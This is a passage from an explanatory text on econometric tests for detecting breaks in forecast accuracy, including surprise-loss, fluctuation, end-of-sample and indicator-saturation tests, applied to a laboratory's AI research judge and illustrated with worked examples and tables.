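A before-and-after test needs a known break date and a second judge. A laboratory that already uses a judge may have neither, but it has a record of the judge's forecasts and the outcomes. Econometricians have developed tests that need little more than such a record.

### Testing the forecasts instead of the model

The classical way to find a break is to compare a model's coefficients before and after a date. A language model has billions of coefficients, and none stands for the average payoff of type A research. But anyone with a forecast and its outcome can calculate a loss, a number for how bad the forecast was. The loss could be the squared error, or 1 for a wrong pick between two papers and 0 for a right one.

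A model's coefficients can mislead even an evaluator who knows the model. Rossi (2022) points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. In the earlier example, a rise in persistence from 0.5 to 0.7 barely raised the typical error.

The inputs to a model can also change while its rule stays correct. In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) simulated a series that always responded in the same way to actual US unemployment figures. A standard test for changes in coefficients falsely detected a break in every simulation. Their own test of the forecasts gave false alarms in 3–8% of simulations with 150 months of data for estimation and 150 for forecasting, close to the intended 5%. Similarly, a research judge may start to read many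 more computer science papers without its preferences going out of date.

Giacomini and Rossi's 2009 test compares a forecaster's performance only with what its own past record suggests, so a forecaster that has always been mediocre passes.

### The surprise loss

The surprise loss is a new loss minus the average loss in the period used to fit the model. If the forecaster is as good as before, surprise losses should average about zero. With n₀ earlier losses and n₁ new ones, the test statistic is

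t = √n₁ × (average surprise loss) / σ̂.

If nobody refits the model and the losses are unrelated from month to month, σ̂² is the variance of the new losses times (1 + n₁/n₀). The factor in brackets allows for estimation error in the old average. The evaluator reports a forecast breakdown at the 5% level if t exceeds 1.645.

The judge from the example has 100 months of forecasts for type A before a change and 12 after it. The table shows typical values. The last column uses the error instead of the squared error.

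| Change in type A | Average new loss | Average surprise loss | t | t for raw errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean falls from 1 to 0 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| Noise doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Noise halves from 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −6.9 | 0 |

Doubling the noise produces a slightly larger surprise loss than the fall in the mean does, and it also triggers the test. The judge's forecasts are wrong and need correcting after the mean falls, but after the noise doubles they are still the best available, and replacing the judge would not help. Giacomini and Rossi accept that a forecaster cannot decide what to do from a rejection alone. But a rejection does mean that any margin of error published with the forecasts is unreliable, whatever the cause.

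Testing the raw errors separates the two cases. A least-squares model's errors average zero over the data it was fitted to, so this version tests for bias. The squared-error version is still needed because this one misses changes whose errors cancel, such as the reversed effect of team size in the earlier example.

Squaring also hides small biases. A bias of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the average loss, but a bias of 0.1 adds only 0.01. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations of a single lasting shift in the mean, their test detected the shift less often than a coefficient test or a bias test. But theirs was the only one of the three that could detect a rise in noise.

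A model also tends to fit its training data too well, which makes the old average loss too low. In simulations with 150 forecasts and a rolling estimation window of 50 observations, the test falsely detected a breakdown in 49% of stable records. Giacomini and Rossi's correction, which subtracts an amount proportional to the number of coefficients, reduced this to 7%.

That correction is designed for small linear models and would be of little use for a language model. A laboratory could instead compute the old average on papers that the judge did not see in training. The Qwen2.5-32B judge that Tong and his co-authors built was wrong on 18.5% of 1,000 pairs of such papers from the training years and on 26.1% of 904 pairs from 2025. The surprise loss is 0.076 and t is about 3.8, which is a clear breakdown. But the untrained base model also did worse on the 2025 pairs, so some of the surprise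 loss may be due to those pairs being harder.

### Forecasts of US inflation

Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to the Phillips curve, a model that forecasts inflation from unemployment and past inflation. They re-estimated it over a rolling window, using only data available at the time of each forecast. They tried five versions, which differed in how many past months they included. For forecasts a year ahead, all five showed a breakdown, with p-values of 0.002 or less. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.) For forecasts three months ahead, four of the five showed no breakdown.

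The result depended on the data. With revised figures covering 1948 to 2004, they found a breakdown for forecasts one month ahead but not for forecasts a year ahead. But when they related the year-ahead surprise losses in the revised data to inflation's volatility and the Federal Reserve's behaviour, they found evidence of breakdowns while Paul Volcker was chair, from 1979 to 1987, but not under his successor. Averaging over a much longer period can evidently hide a failure that lasted eight years.

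### Comparing two forecasters over a rolling window

A second forecaster helps to separate a worse judge from a harder test, because anything that makes outcomes harder to predict tends to affect both. The usual comparison, the Diebold–Mariano test, takes the difference between the two forecasters' losses and tests whether it averages zero over the whole record. This can hide a reversal. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, therefore proposed a fluctuation test, which they published in a journal in 2010. It repeats the comparison over a window that moves through the record. For a window of w forecasts, the statistic is

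F = (sum of the loss differences in the window) / (σ̂√w),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the loss differences, adjusted if they are correlated over time. If F crosses a boundary at any point, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the two forecasters were equally accurate throughout.

Suppose the judge's rival forecasts that next month's payoff from type A will equal this month's. The record covers 96 months before A's mean payoff fell and 15 months after.

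| Period | Judge's average loss | Rival's average loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 months before the break | 0.090 | 0.120 | −0.030 |
| 15 months after the break | 0.340 | 0.142 | 0.198 |
| Whole record | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.001 |
| Latest 12 months | 0.340 | 0.120 | 0.220 |

Over the whole record, the two look equally good. Over the latest 12 months the rival is far better, and F is about 4.4.

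The boundary has to be higher than the usual 1.96 because the evaluator tests the record many times. With ten separate windows and no real difference, the chance that at least one statistic exceeds 1.96 in either direction is 40%, and adding overlapping windows raises it further. For an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the boundary is about 3.4 if the window covers a tenth of the record and about 2.8 if it covers half, because longer windows give fewer independent tests.

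Longer windows also make recent changes harder to detect. In the example, a window of 55 months gives an F of only 1.4 at the end of the record, well below 2.8. In a very short window, a few unusual outcomes can dominate the result. Krueger's software for the statistical language R accepts windows from 10% to 90% of the record. Evaluators should choose a window length before they see the results, because trying all of them and reporting the most striking result brings back the problem of repeated looking.

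In the 2007 paper, Giacomini and Rossi compared a model of the European economy built from economic theory with statistical models that forecast each variable from past values of all the variables. The theoretical model's performance improved relative to that of the statistical models during the 1990s. Earlier studies had compared such models only by their average performance over a whole period, which can hide such a change.

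### Short failures and unknown dates

Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, argues that the breakdown test averages over too long a period. He gives the example of a method that does well from the mid-1980s, fails from 2007 to 2012 and then recovers. If half the data are used for fitting and half for forecasting, the test can miss the failure because it averages in the good years, although any forecaster who had known about the failure would have reconsidered the method.

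The judge's record can show the same thing. Suppose it has 120 months of old losses and 120 of new ones, and A's payoffs fall short of the forecasts by 0.5 for six months and then recover. Over all the new months, the average surprise loss is 0.0125 and t is about 0.6. Over the six bad months alone, t is about 1.8. Casini's test divides the record into short blocks and uses the largest change in average surprise loss between them, with a threshold that allows for the search across blocks. His simulations show the greatest gains when a failure is short or comes late in the record, which is where a new break always falls for a judge in use.

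The breakdown test also depends on the date that separates old losses from new ones. Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024) report in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* that the test loses power if this date is not close to the break. Perron and Yamamoto (2021) therefore try many dates. For each possible length of the fitting period, they find the date in the later losses with the strongest evidence of a shift in the average loss, then take the largest result over all the lengths. The critical values account for both searches.

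Perron and Yamamoto recommend keeping the model fixed during the test, because refitting it lets the failure affect the standard of comparison. Suppose an evaluator compares each new loss with the average loss over the previous 24 months. Immediately after the fall in A's mean, the average surprise loss is 0.25. A year later, half of the 24 months come from the new regime, so the average surprise loss is 0.125. After two years it is zero, although the forecasts have not improved. A laboratory that retrains its judge every year should therefore keep a frozen copy for monitoring.

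Some tests become less likely to detect a break as it gets larger. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe simulations in which the power of one common test could fall to zero as the change in the mean grew. This can happen when the break inflates the estimate of the noise. In the comparison with the rival, the loss differences had a standard deviation of about 0.11 before the break, but σ̂ for the whole record was 0.17. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard structural break tests to the average of the loss differences as an alternative to the fluctuation test.

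Kreye and Sibbertsen address false alarms. In a series with long memory, the effect of a shock fades so slowly that an ordinary run of high values can look like a new level. If a forecast of such a series is biased, its losses have long memory too. With bias b and the series x above its average, the squared error contains the term 2bx, which rises and falls with the series. An unbiased forecast has no such term, so its losses have less long memory or none. A location shift that makes a judge biased can therefore also make its losses harder to interpret.

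In simulations with 500 observations, Kreye and Sibbertsen found that the Perron–Yamamoto test gave too many false alarms in every long-memory setting they tried. Their version adjusts the noise estimate and the method of dating the break, and its false alarm rate was closer to the intended level, though slightly low on average. When they applied it to electricity prices, they found that the energy crisis that began in 2021 caused a forecast break in Europe, but the results for the United States were mixed. Research payoffs might have long memory too, since a fashionable topic can attract citations for years and then fade slowly.

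### Testing as outcomes arrive

A laboratory needs to know about a break while it can still change its plans, but the tests above examine a finished record. Giacomini and Rossi's 2007 paper includes a sequential test, which repeatedly checks whether two forecasters' relative accuracy still matches their past record. As with the fluctuation test, the test's boundary must account for every check.

A simple way to limit false alarms over repeated reviews is to divide the allowed false alarm rate among them. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend a 1% level for each test when searching for up to five breaks, so that the overall rate stays below 5%. A laboratory could use the same rule for five yearly reviews of its judge. The threshold for t at each review would then be 2.33 instead of 1.645. In the first table, the fall in A's mean, with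 a t of 2.5, would still trigger an alarm after a year, but the doubling of the noise, with a t of 1.7, would not.

If the reviews have no planned end, the 5% risk of a false alarm cannot be divided equally among them. The laboratory could allow 2.5% at the first review and halve the amount at each later one. The total would never exceed 5%, but breaks would become harder to detect as the years passed. Restarting the schedule every five years avoids this, though each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

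Strict thresholds are a disadvantage when outcomes are slow. If payoffs arrive a year late, so does the first surprise loss after a break. The next section gives an estimate of how many more such losses the laboratory would need to reach the threshold.

### Outcomes only for chosen work

All of these tests need outcomes, so they cannot check forecasts about work that nobody does. Suppose the laboratory funds only type A because the judge forecasts an average payoff of 1 for A and 0.4 for B, and no other group works on either type.

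| Change | Judge's error on funded work | Average surprise loss | Monthly payoff missed by staying with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mean falls from 1 to 0 | Too high by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| B's payoff rises from 0.4 to 1.5 | None | 0 | 0.5 |

The laboratory loses more from the rise in B than from the fall in A, but the breakdown test does not detect the rise because the forecasts for A are as accurate as before. A fluctuation test would miss it too. Even if a rival had forecast 1.5 for B, the laboratory has no payoff from B against which to score that forecast.

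Selection can also distort the record of funded work. Suppose a laboratory funds the highest-scoring of five ideas that are all worth 1, and each score is the true payoff plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest score will average about 1.35, so the funded idea will fall short of its forecast by about 0.35 on average, even if nothing has changed. An evaluator who compared this error with the judge's errors on unselected training papers would report a break that had not happened. The evaluator should instead compare it with errors on ideas that the judge chose in the same way before the suspected break.

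When another group does work that a laboratory rejected, the group's published papers fill part of the gap by showing how the work turned out. If most laboratories used similar judges, they would tend to reject the same kinds of work, and they could all fail to notice if that work became more valuable.

A laboratory can also fund some low-scoring work on purpose. Suppose it runs ten projects a month and always gives one to type B. While A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.4, the laboratory gives up 0.6 a month, or 36 over five years, which is 6% of what ten type A projects a month would have produced. If B's payoff then rises to 1.5, the reserved project reveals the change, and moving the other nine to B gains 4.5 a month, which makes up for the 36 in eight months. The laboratory should then keep one project in A, in case A becomes the better type again. One outcome is enough here because all B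 projects have the same payoff at any given time. Real projects vary, so the laboratory would need several outcomes from B before it could trust the change.

If B never improves, the laboratory gets nothing for the 36 except the knowledge that B has not improved. To set the reserve, the laboratory must therefore weigh a small, certain loss against a gain that depends on how often neglected work improves, and it cannot learn how often that happens without a reserve.

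The laboratory should choose the reserved projects at random from the ideas it would otherwise reject. If it chose the rejected ideas that looked best, their payoffs would probably overstate the value of the rest. Suppose it has 100 ideas, funds the ten with the highest scores and draws nine at random from the other 90. The top ten return 1 on average and the nine return 0.4. A simple average of the 19 outcomes is 0.72, but this is far too high for all 100 ideas. Each randomly drawn idea represents ten rejected ones, so the laboratory should count it ten times, which lowers the estimate to 0.46. It can repeat this calculation every year and test the estimate for rejected ideas for a break, as it does with the payoffs of the ideas it funds for their high scores.

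## How many outcomes it takes to detect a break

The number of outcomes a laboratory needs to detect a break in its judge's record depends mainly on how large the change is compared with the ordinary scatter of the errors. The most common break tests delay detection because they exclude possible break dates near the end of the record.

### Why standard tests leave out recent months

When nobody knows the date of a possible break, the standard test tries many dates. For each date, it fits one model to the data before and another to the data after, and measures how much better the pair fits than a single model. The test result is the largest improvement over all the dates. Near either end of the record, one of the two models has only a few observations, so it can fit them well by chance even when nothing has changed. Evaluators therefore leave out the dates near both ends, which econometricians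 call trimming.

Boldea and Hall give 15% of the record as the usual minimum length for each regime, which excludes break dates near either end of the record. In the running example, the judge has 100 months of payoffs before the mean of type A falls from 1 to 0. The search can't consider the true break date until the new regime has lasted 18 months, when the record is 118 months long and 15% of it is 17.7 months. With 1,000 earlier months, the new regime would have to last 177 months. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, conclude that this trimming makes it impossible to detect very recent breaks in real time.

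The test can still raise an alarm earlier by placing the break too far back, but it then mixes old observations in with the new ones. McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, simulated series of 200 observations in which the intercept rose by one standard deviation of the noise shortly before the end. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level detected the change.

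| Observations after the break | Test splits the data at the break | Test splits the data 15% from the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 42% |
| 6 | 68% | 21% |
| 3 | 40% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 7% |

In a series of 3,200 observations with eight after the break, the rates were 81% and 6.5%. A test that detects 6.5% of breaks is almost useless, because it gives an alarm 5% of the time when there is no break.

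An analyst can trim less, but the alarm threshold depends on which dates the test searches. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* warns that two analysts who trim different amounts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Testing the last few outcomes

An evaluator worried about recent months can test them directly. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2002) presents a test of whether the last m observations follow the same process as the earlier ones, where m can be as small as one. Gregory Chow's 1960 test for the same purpose assumes independent and normally distributed errors. Andrews's test avoids that assumption by taking the threshold for an alarm from the data.

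A simplified version for the judge works as follows:

1. Add up the judge's last three errors.
2. Calculate the same sum for every run of three consecutive months in the earlier record. A record of 100 months has 98 such runs.
3. Report a break if the latest sum is lower than about 95% of the earlier ones.

The test works with few new outcomes because it does not need to estimate a new model from them. The old record shows how much a three-month sum normally varies, including any tendency for bad months to cluster. In the running example, the threshold would be about −0.85 and the sum after the break averages −1.5, so the test detects the break 89% of the time.

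The threshold is imprecise because it depends on the five lowest sums in the old record, whose 98 overlapping runs contain only about as much information as 33 separate ones. It also mixes two regimes if the old record contains an earlier break. *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* (Andrews and Kim, 2003) extends the method to long-run relationships between wandering series, such as money and income in the British example.

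McCracken notes that these end-of-sample tests have reasonable power in simulations, but that their power does not approach 100% as the record before the break grows. In his own simulations with three observations after the break, the Chow test detected the break 40% of the time whether the series had 200 observations or 3,200, because a longer history gives a more precise estimate of the old average but no information about the new one.

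### The rule of thumb

The calculation uses the shift-to-noise ratio d, which is the change in the mean forecast error divided by the standard deviation σ of a single error. In the running example, the mean error changes by 0.5 and σ is 0.3, so d is 1.67.

Suppose the evaluator knows σ and knows that the errors used to average zero. The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A one-sided 5% test reports a break when this average is more than 1.645σ/√n from zero in the suspected direction. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true shift dσ must exceed it by another 0.842σ/√n. So

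dσ = (1.645 + 0.842)σ/√n, which gives n ≈ 6.2/d².

| d | Outcomes needed | Total shortfall by then, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 99 | 25 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it. The last column is that number multiplied by the size of the shift, which gives the total loss if the laboratory could have moved to work that still yielded what type A used to yield. A small break therefore causes a larger total loss before anyone detects it than a large one does.

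McCracken's simulation results are close to the formula's. His test is for changes in either direction, so 1.96 replaces 1.645 in the formula. With d = 1, the formula gives a power of 69% for six outcomes and 89% for ten, and he found 68% and 86%.

The rule also shows the advantage of testing each kind of work separately. In the earlier example, a judge's accuracy fell from 80% to 74% overall, but to 20% on the tenth of pairs that compare type A with type B. Detecting the overall fall takes about 290 pairs. Detecting the fall among the A–B pairs takes four of them, or about 40 pairs in total. If the laboratory did not know where to look and tested ten kinds of pair, it would need a stricter threshold for each, which would raise the requirement to seven A–B pairs, or about 70 pairs in total.

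### Why real tests need more

The rule assumes that the evaluator knows the old average error exactly. If the evaluator has to estimate it from 100 earlier outcomes, a shift of d = 0.5 needs 33 new outcomes instead of 25. A shift of d = 0.25 needs more than 9,000 instead of 99, because the uncertainty in the old average alone is almost too large for the test to detect a shift that small reliably.

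The size of the noise is also uncertain. McCracken simulated a test that estimates the noise only from errors after the suspected break. In stable series of 200 observations, the test gave a false alarm 19% of the time with three such errors and 30% with two, instead of the intended 5%. The evaluator can estimate the noise from the old record if the noise did not change at the break. Otherwise the evaluator must estimate it from the new errors and use a higher threshold, which raises the number of outcomes needed from 7 to 8 for d = 1 and from 25 to 27 for d = 0.5.

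Correlated errors are a larger problem. If half of each month's error carries over to the next month, the average of many errors has about three times the variance it would have if they were independent, so the evaluator needs about three times as many outcomes. Citations to papers on the same topic are probably correlated in this way.

The evaluator rarely knows when the break happened. Testing ten possible dates and dividing the 5% equally among them raises the requirement to about 11.7/d², or 12 outcomes for d = 1. Testing a single guessed date makes the break easier to miss if the guess is wrong. In McCracken's simulations with ten observations after the break, the test detected it 86% of the time when it split the data at the right place, 71% when it treated the last 17 observations as new, and 33% when it treated only the last three as new.

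### From outcomes to months

The time from a break to its detection is

detection delay = outcome lag + n / (outcomes per month).

If payoffs in the running example arrive 12 months late, one for each month, they still arrive in order. The evaluator can therefore compare each payoff with what the judge would have forecast from the previous one, and d stays at 1.67. The detection delay is 12 + 3 = 15 months.

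The table compares this case with two others, benchmark results and citations. The calculations assume ten outcomes a month for each, with benchmark results arriving after one month and citations becoming a fair measure after 36 months.

| d | Running example, 12 months late | Benchmark results, 1 month late | Citations, 36 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 15 months | 1.3 months | 36.3 months |
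| 1 | 19 months | 1.7 months | 36.7 months |
| 0.5 | 37 months | 3.5 months | 38.5 months |
| 0.25 | 111 months | 10.9 months | 45.9 months |

With benchmark results, most of the delay in detecting a small shift comes from collecting enough outcomes, so running more experiments helps. With citations, most of the delay is the 36-month outcome lag, which tracking more papers can't shorten. For d = 0.25, tracking 100 papers a month instead of ten would reduce the total delay from 45.9 months to 37.

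A laboratory could use an early measure instead, such as citations after six months. Early counts are noisier, so d would be lower. Suppose one paper a month reaches each age and d is 1 for citations after 36 months. The delay is then 43 months. With six-month counts, the delay is 31 months if d is 0.5, but 105 months if d is 0.25. The early measure is faster only if its d is above about 0.4. It must also reflect the same change, which early citations may not.

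### Testing every month

These delays apply to a single test, but a laboratory that wants an early warning would test every month. The table shows how many more outcomes it would need to reduce false alarms.

| False alarm rate of each monthly test | Average gap between false alarms | Outcomes needed, d = 1.67 | Outcomes needed, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 3 | 25 |
| 1% | 100 months | 4 | 41 |
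| 0.1% | 1,000 months | 6 | 62 |

The better threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake loses. Suppose a false alarm leads the laboratory to fund type B for six months while A is still better by 0.6 a month, a loss of 3.6. After a real break, each month of delay loses 0.4. If real breaks come every five years and d is 1.67, the 5% test loses about 0.20 a month on average, almost all of it from false alarms. The 0.1% test loses about 0.04, because it raises far fewer false alarms and takes only three more months to detect a large break. The 0.1% test is much less attractive for small breaks, since it needs 37 more outcomes when d is 0.5.

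Eklund and colleagues studied CUSUM monitoring, a method designed for repeated testing. It adds up the standardised forecast errors and gives an alarm when the total crosses a boundary. The boundary limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, and the method needs no trimming. But the total also includes the noise from before the break. After 100 stable months, it is typically about 10 standard deviations of a single error from zero. In the running example, the errors from the first three months after the break add only 5.

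In their simulations, monitoring began after 100 observations, a break came at observation 110 and the forecasts ran to observation 150. After an alarm, the forecaster gradually moved to a model that used only later data. When the intercept rose from 0 to 1.2, monitoring reduced the typical forecast error by 5% compared with ignoring the break. Using only the latest 20 observations, without any test, reduced it by 25%. When there was no break, that simpler rule increased the error by 9%, while monitoring did not increase it.

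### How much old data to keep

A laboratory that detects a break after three outcomes has only three post-break observations for refitting its model. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that keeping some of the older data can produce better forecasts than discarding all of it. The older observations bias the estimate towards the previous regime, but they also make it less noisy.

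The simplest case is a type of research without persistence, where the best forecast is the mean. If the laboratory averages a old payoffs and b new ones, the error in its estimate adds

1/(a + b) + d²(a/(a + b))²

to the mean squared forecast error, measured in units of the noise variance. The first part is noise in the estimate and the second is bias. With d = 0.5 and three new payoffs, using only the new ones adds 0.33. Including the six most recent old payoffs as well lowers this to 0.22, and even using all 100 old payoffs gives 0.25.

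| d | Old payoffs to keep, with 3 new ones | Old payoffs to keep, with 12 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | All 100 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

The gains are modest because most of the forecast error is noise that no estimate can remove. In the example with d = 0.5, keeping six old payoffs reduces the typical forecast error by about 4%. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that, in regression models whose inputs are unrelated to the noise, it is better to keep more old data when the break is small, when there are few new observations, and when the noise increased at the break. In models that use past values of the series, how much old data to keep also depends on the direction of the break, according to *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*.

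In practice the forecaster does not know d or the break date. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with a large break after observation 75 of 100, the average estimated date was 62. Calculating the best window from such estimates generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. They found that estimating the date works well for large breaks, but that methods that compare or average many windows without estimating the date did better for small ones.

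This limits the harm from breaks that are too small to detect, because a model that keeps all its old data still forecasts the next outcome fairly well. But the bias stays the same from month to month, so the losses in the earlier table keep growing if the laboratory could be funding something better.

### What counts as early enough

Detection is early enough if the delay is short compared with both the length of the new regime and the time needed to redirect work. The number of months in which the laboratory benefits from the discovery is

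length of the new regime − detection delay − time to redirect.

Suppose redirecting work takes six months, because staff have to finish projects and learn new methods. The table uses the running example and the rows for d = 1 from the other two cases.

| Payoff | Detection delay | Months of benefit in a 2-year regime | Months of benefit in a 5-year regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | 1.7 months | 16 | 52 |
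| Running example | 15 months | 3 | 39 |
| Citations | 36.7 months | None | 17 |

In the running example, switching to type B gains 0.4 a month. In a two-year regime, the laboratory would gain only 1.2 in the three months left after the switch, which might be less than it loses by moving. An 18-month regime would end three months before the laboratory finished moving, and type A could already be the better choice again.

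A faster test helps less when redirecting work takes longer. If redirecting takes a year, cutting the detection delay from two months to one barely changes when the new work starts. If redirecting takes a month, a 15-month detection delay accounts for almost all of the wait. In that case, the laboratory should look for a faster measure of payoff before trying to make its staff more flexible.

The laboratory cannot know how long a new regime will last, but the length of earlier regimes in the same field gives a rough guide. If they lasted about two years and judging work by its citations takes three, no test based on citations can be useful, however powerful. The later section "Dating breaks in machine learning's trend series" examines the lags observed in that field. Eklund and colleagues simulated recurring breaks that came every 2 to 100 periods on average. They did not try monitoring in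 these simulations because they considered it unsuitable for such breaks.

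## Telling a one-off breakthrough from a new regime

The previous section's calculations assume that a change in the judge's errors is real and lasting. When the first surprising outcome arrives, nobody knows whether it is an outlier, meaning a value far from the rest that has little bearing on later months, or the first month of a new regime.

Suppose type A's payoff was 1 last month, so the judge forecast 1, and this month's reading is 0.5. Official statisticians faced the same problem on a much larger scale when the pandemic began. Eurostat's *Guidance on time-series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* lists three main ways to model an unusual value at the end of a series: an additive outlier, a transitory change and a level shift (another name for a location shift). The judge's old model forecasts 0.75 for next month in all three cases, but the expected payoffs differ.

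| What happened | Statisticians' name | Expected payoff next month | Average error of the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading was wrong, and A really paid 1 | Additive outlier | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| A had a bad month, and the effect is wearing off | Transitory change | 0.75 | 0 |
| A's mean fell from 1 to 0 | Level shift | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The judge should raise its next forecast by 0.25 if the reading was wrong, but lower it by 0.5 if the mean has fallen. The reading alone isn't enough to tell which happened, and ordinary noise pushes a payoff this far below its forecast about one month in 20.

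### The cost of each mistake

If the judge mistakes a bad month for a level shift, it forecasts 0.25 when the payoff averages 0.75, and it can return to its old model after that single error of 0.5. If it mistakes a level shift for a bad month, its forecasts are too high by 0.5 every month, which adds up to 6 over a year. A judge that would need a year to notice the shift should therefore treat a surprising drop as lasting whenever the chance that it is lasting is above 1 in 13, or about 8%.

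A laboratory that acts on the forecasts can lose more by mistaking one bad month for a level shift than by missing a real shift, even though the first mistake is the smaller one for a forecaster. If the laboratory moves all its funding to type B after one bad month and no other group works on A, it cannot see that A has recovered, and it loses 0.6 a month for as long as it stays with B. If it stays with A after a level shift, it loses 0.4 a month but keeps receiving A's poor payoffs as evidence of the shift. The laboratory can avoid this reversal by keeping at least one project in A.

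### A dummy variable for every month

Indicator saturation is a method for searching a record for outliers and shifts at unknown dates. It uses indicators, or dummy variables, which are columns of ones and zeros that mark certain dates. An impulse indicator is 1 in a single month and 0 in all others, so its coefficient measures how far that month was from the average.

Doornik, Hendry and Pretis (2013), in *Step-indicator Saturation*, describe the basic procedure. For a record of 100 forecast errors, it works as follows:

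1. Add the impulse indicators for months 1 to 50 to a model of the average. Months 51 to 100 then determine the average and the noise.
2. Note which indicators are significant. At the 1% level, the coefficient must be more than about 2.6 standard errors from zero.
3. Remove all 50, add the indicators for months 51 to 100, and again note the significant ones.
4. Put the indicators from both rounds into one model and keep those that are still significant.

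The expected number of false retentions is the significance level times the number of indicators, so at 1% a stable record of 100 months should produce about one false indicator. A false impulse indicator does little harm, because it only removes one month from the estimate of the average.

A step indicator is 1 up to a given month and 0 afterwards. One is enough to describe a lasting shift. A one-off in month 40 needs two with opposite signs, one ending in month 39 and the other in month 40, which cancel in every month except 40.

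Step indicators go through the same four stages, but the analyst has to eliminate them gradually. When 50 neighbouring step indicators are in the model together, each coefficient except the last in the block is the difference between one month's value and the next. A shift then has to be about 3.8 times the noise to have a 50% chance of passing the 1% test. The analyst removes the least significant indicator, which merges two neighbouring stretches into one longer average and makes the remaining coefficients more precise, and repeats this until only significant indicators remain. In simulations with 100 observations and a shift of four times the noise, gradual removal raised the detection rate from 59% to 93%.

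The final stage matters because each block can produce substitutes for a shift in the other. *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation* (Castle, Doornik, Hendry and Pretis, 2015) illustrates this with a series that jumps for its last 25 observations. The first block has no indicator near the jump, so its last indicator is significant instead. The second block contains the correct indicator, and the substitute drops out when the final model includes both. If the shift is in the first half, the substitute appears at the start of the second block. Doornik and his co-authors found it there in 92% of simulations when they left the correct indicator out of the first block, and in 3% when they kept it.

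### Simulated detection rates

In their main simulations, Castle and colleagues used 100 observations and a 1% significance level. The shift separated a short regime at the start of the series from a longer one, and a new regime at the end would reverse that order. The table shows how often a search over many blocks found the shift at exactly the right date. The last column shows the detection rate for an analyst who already knows the date.

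| Length of the short regime | Shift of 2σ | Shift of 4σ | Shift of 2σ, known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 95% | 56% |
| 5 | 57% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 | 57% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 58% | 93% | 100% |
| 35 | 55% | 92% | 100% |

The rates for a 2σ shift barely rise as the regime gets longer because the search often picks a neighbouring month. If dates up to three months off also count as correct, the rate is 91% for a five-month regime and 92% for a ten-month one. A three-month error would rarely matter to a laboratory deciding whether to move its staff, as long as the search finds the shift.

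Doornik and colleagues compared impulse indicators with step indicators. When the mean moved by 2σ for ten months in the middle of the record, impulse indicators alone covered 25% of those months on average, while step indicators covered 98%. Impulse indicators detected a single 4σ outlier 91% of the time, compared with 75% for step indicators.

An analyst can also search over impulse and step indicators together. In the combined search, step indicators still covered at least 97% of the ten-month shift, and impulse indicators covered only about 1%. Ten months at a new level in mid-record were therefore enough to identify the change as a shift rather than a string of outliers. The combined search was less reliable for single outliers, missing 15% of 4σ outliers and 74% of 2σ outliers.

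### Waiting for more outcomes

If the surprise comes in the latest month, no test can distinguish an impulse from a step. The impulse indicator for that month is 1 in that month and 0 in every earlier one. A step indicator that ends one month earlier has the opposite values, so each indicator equals 1 minus the other, and they fit the data equally well in a model with an intercept.

The next outcome is the first that can distinguish them. After a one-off, later errors average zero again, but after a shift they stay at the new level. Castle and colleagues derive the expected t-statistic for a step at a known date. With k errors before the change and n after it, it is

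t = d × √(kn/(k + n)),

where d is the shift-to-noise ratio. Both explanations fit the surprising month, so it doesn't count towards n. With 100 earlier errors, the table gives the number of further outcomes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a lasting shift at the 1% level.

| d | Further outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.67 (running example) | 5 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 93 |

These numbers are higher than in the previous section mainly because the test is stricter. They also exclude the outcome lag.

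Five low months make a one-month event unlikely, but they do not show that the new level will last. A six-month slump would look the same after five months.

A wrong label also matters more when the surprise is recent. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) concludes that leaving such events untreated makes forecasts considerably less accurate, by an amount that depends partly on how far the events are from the forecast origin. In the running example, a false reading that is 0.5 too low in the latest month lowers the next forecast by 0.25. The same false reading ten months earlier would change the forecast by less than 0.01, and only through the estimated mean. A forecaster can therefore leave doubtful outliers in the distant past alone, but the newest one matters most and is the hardest to classify.

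### Objections to indicator saturation

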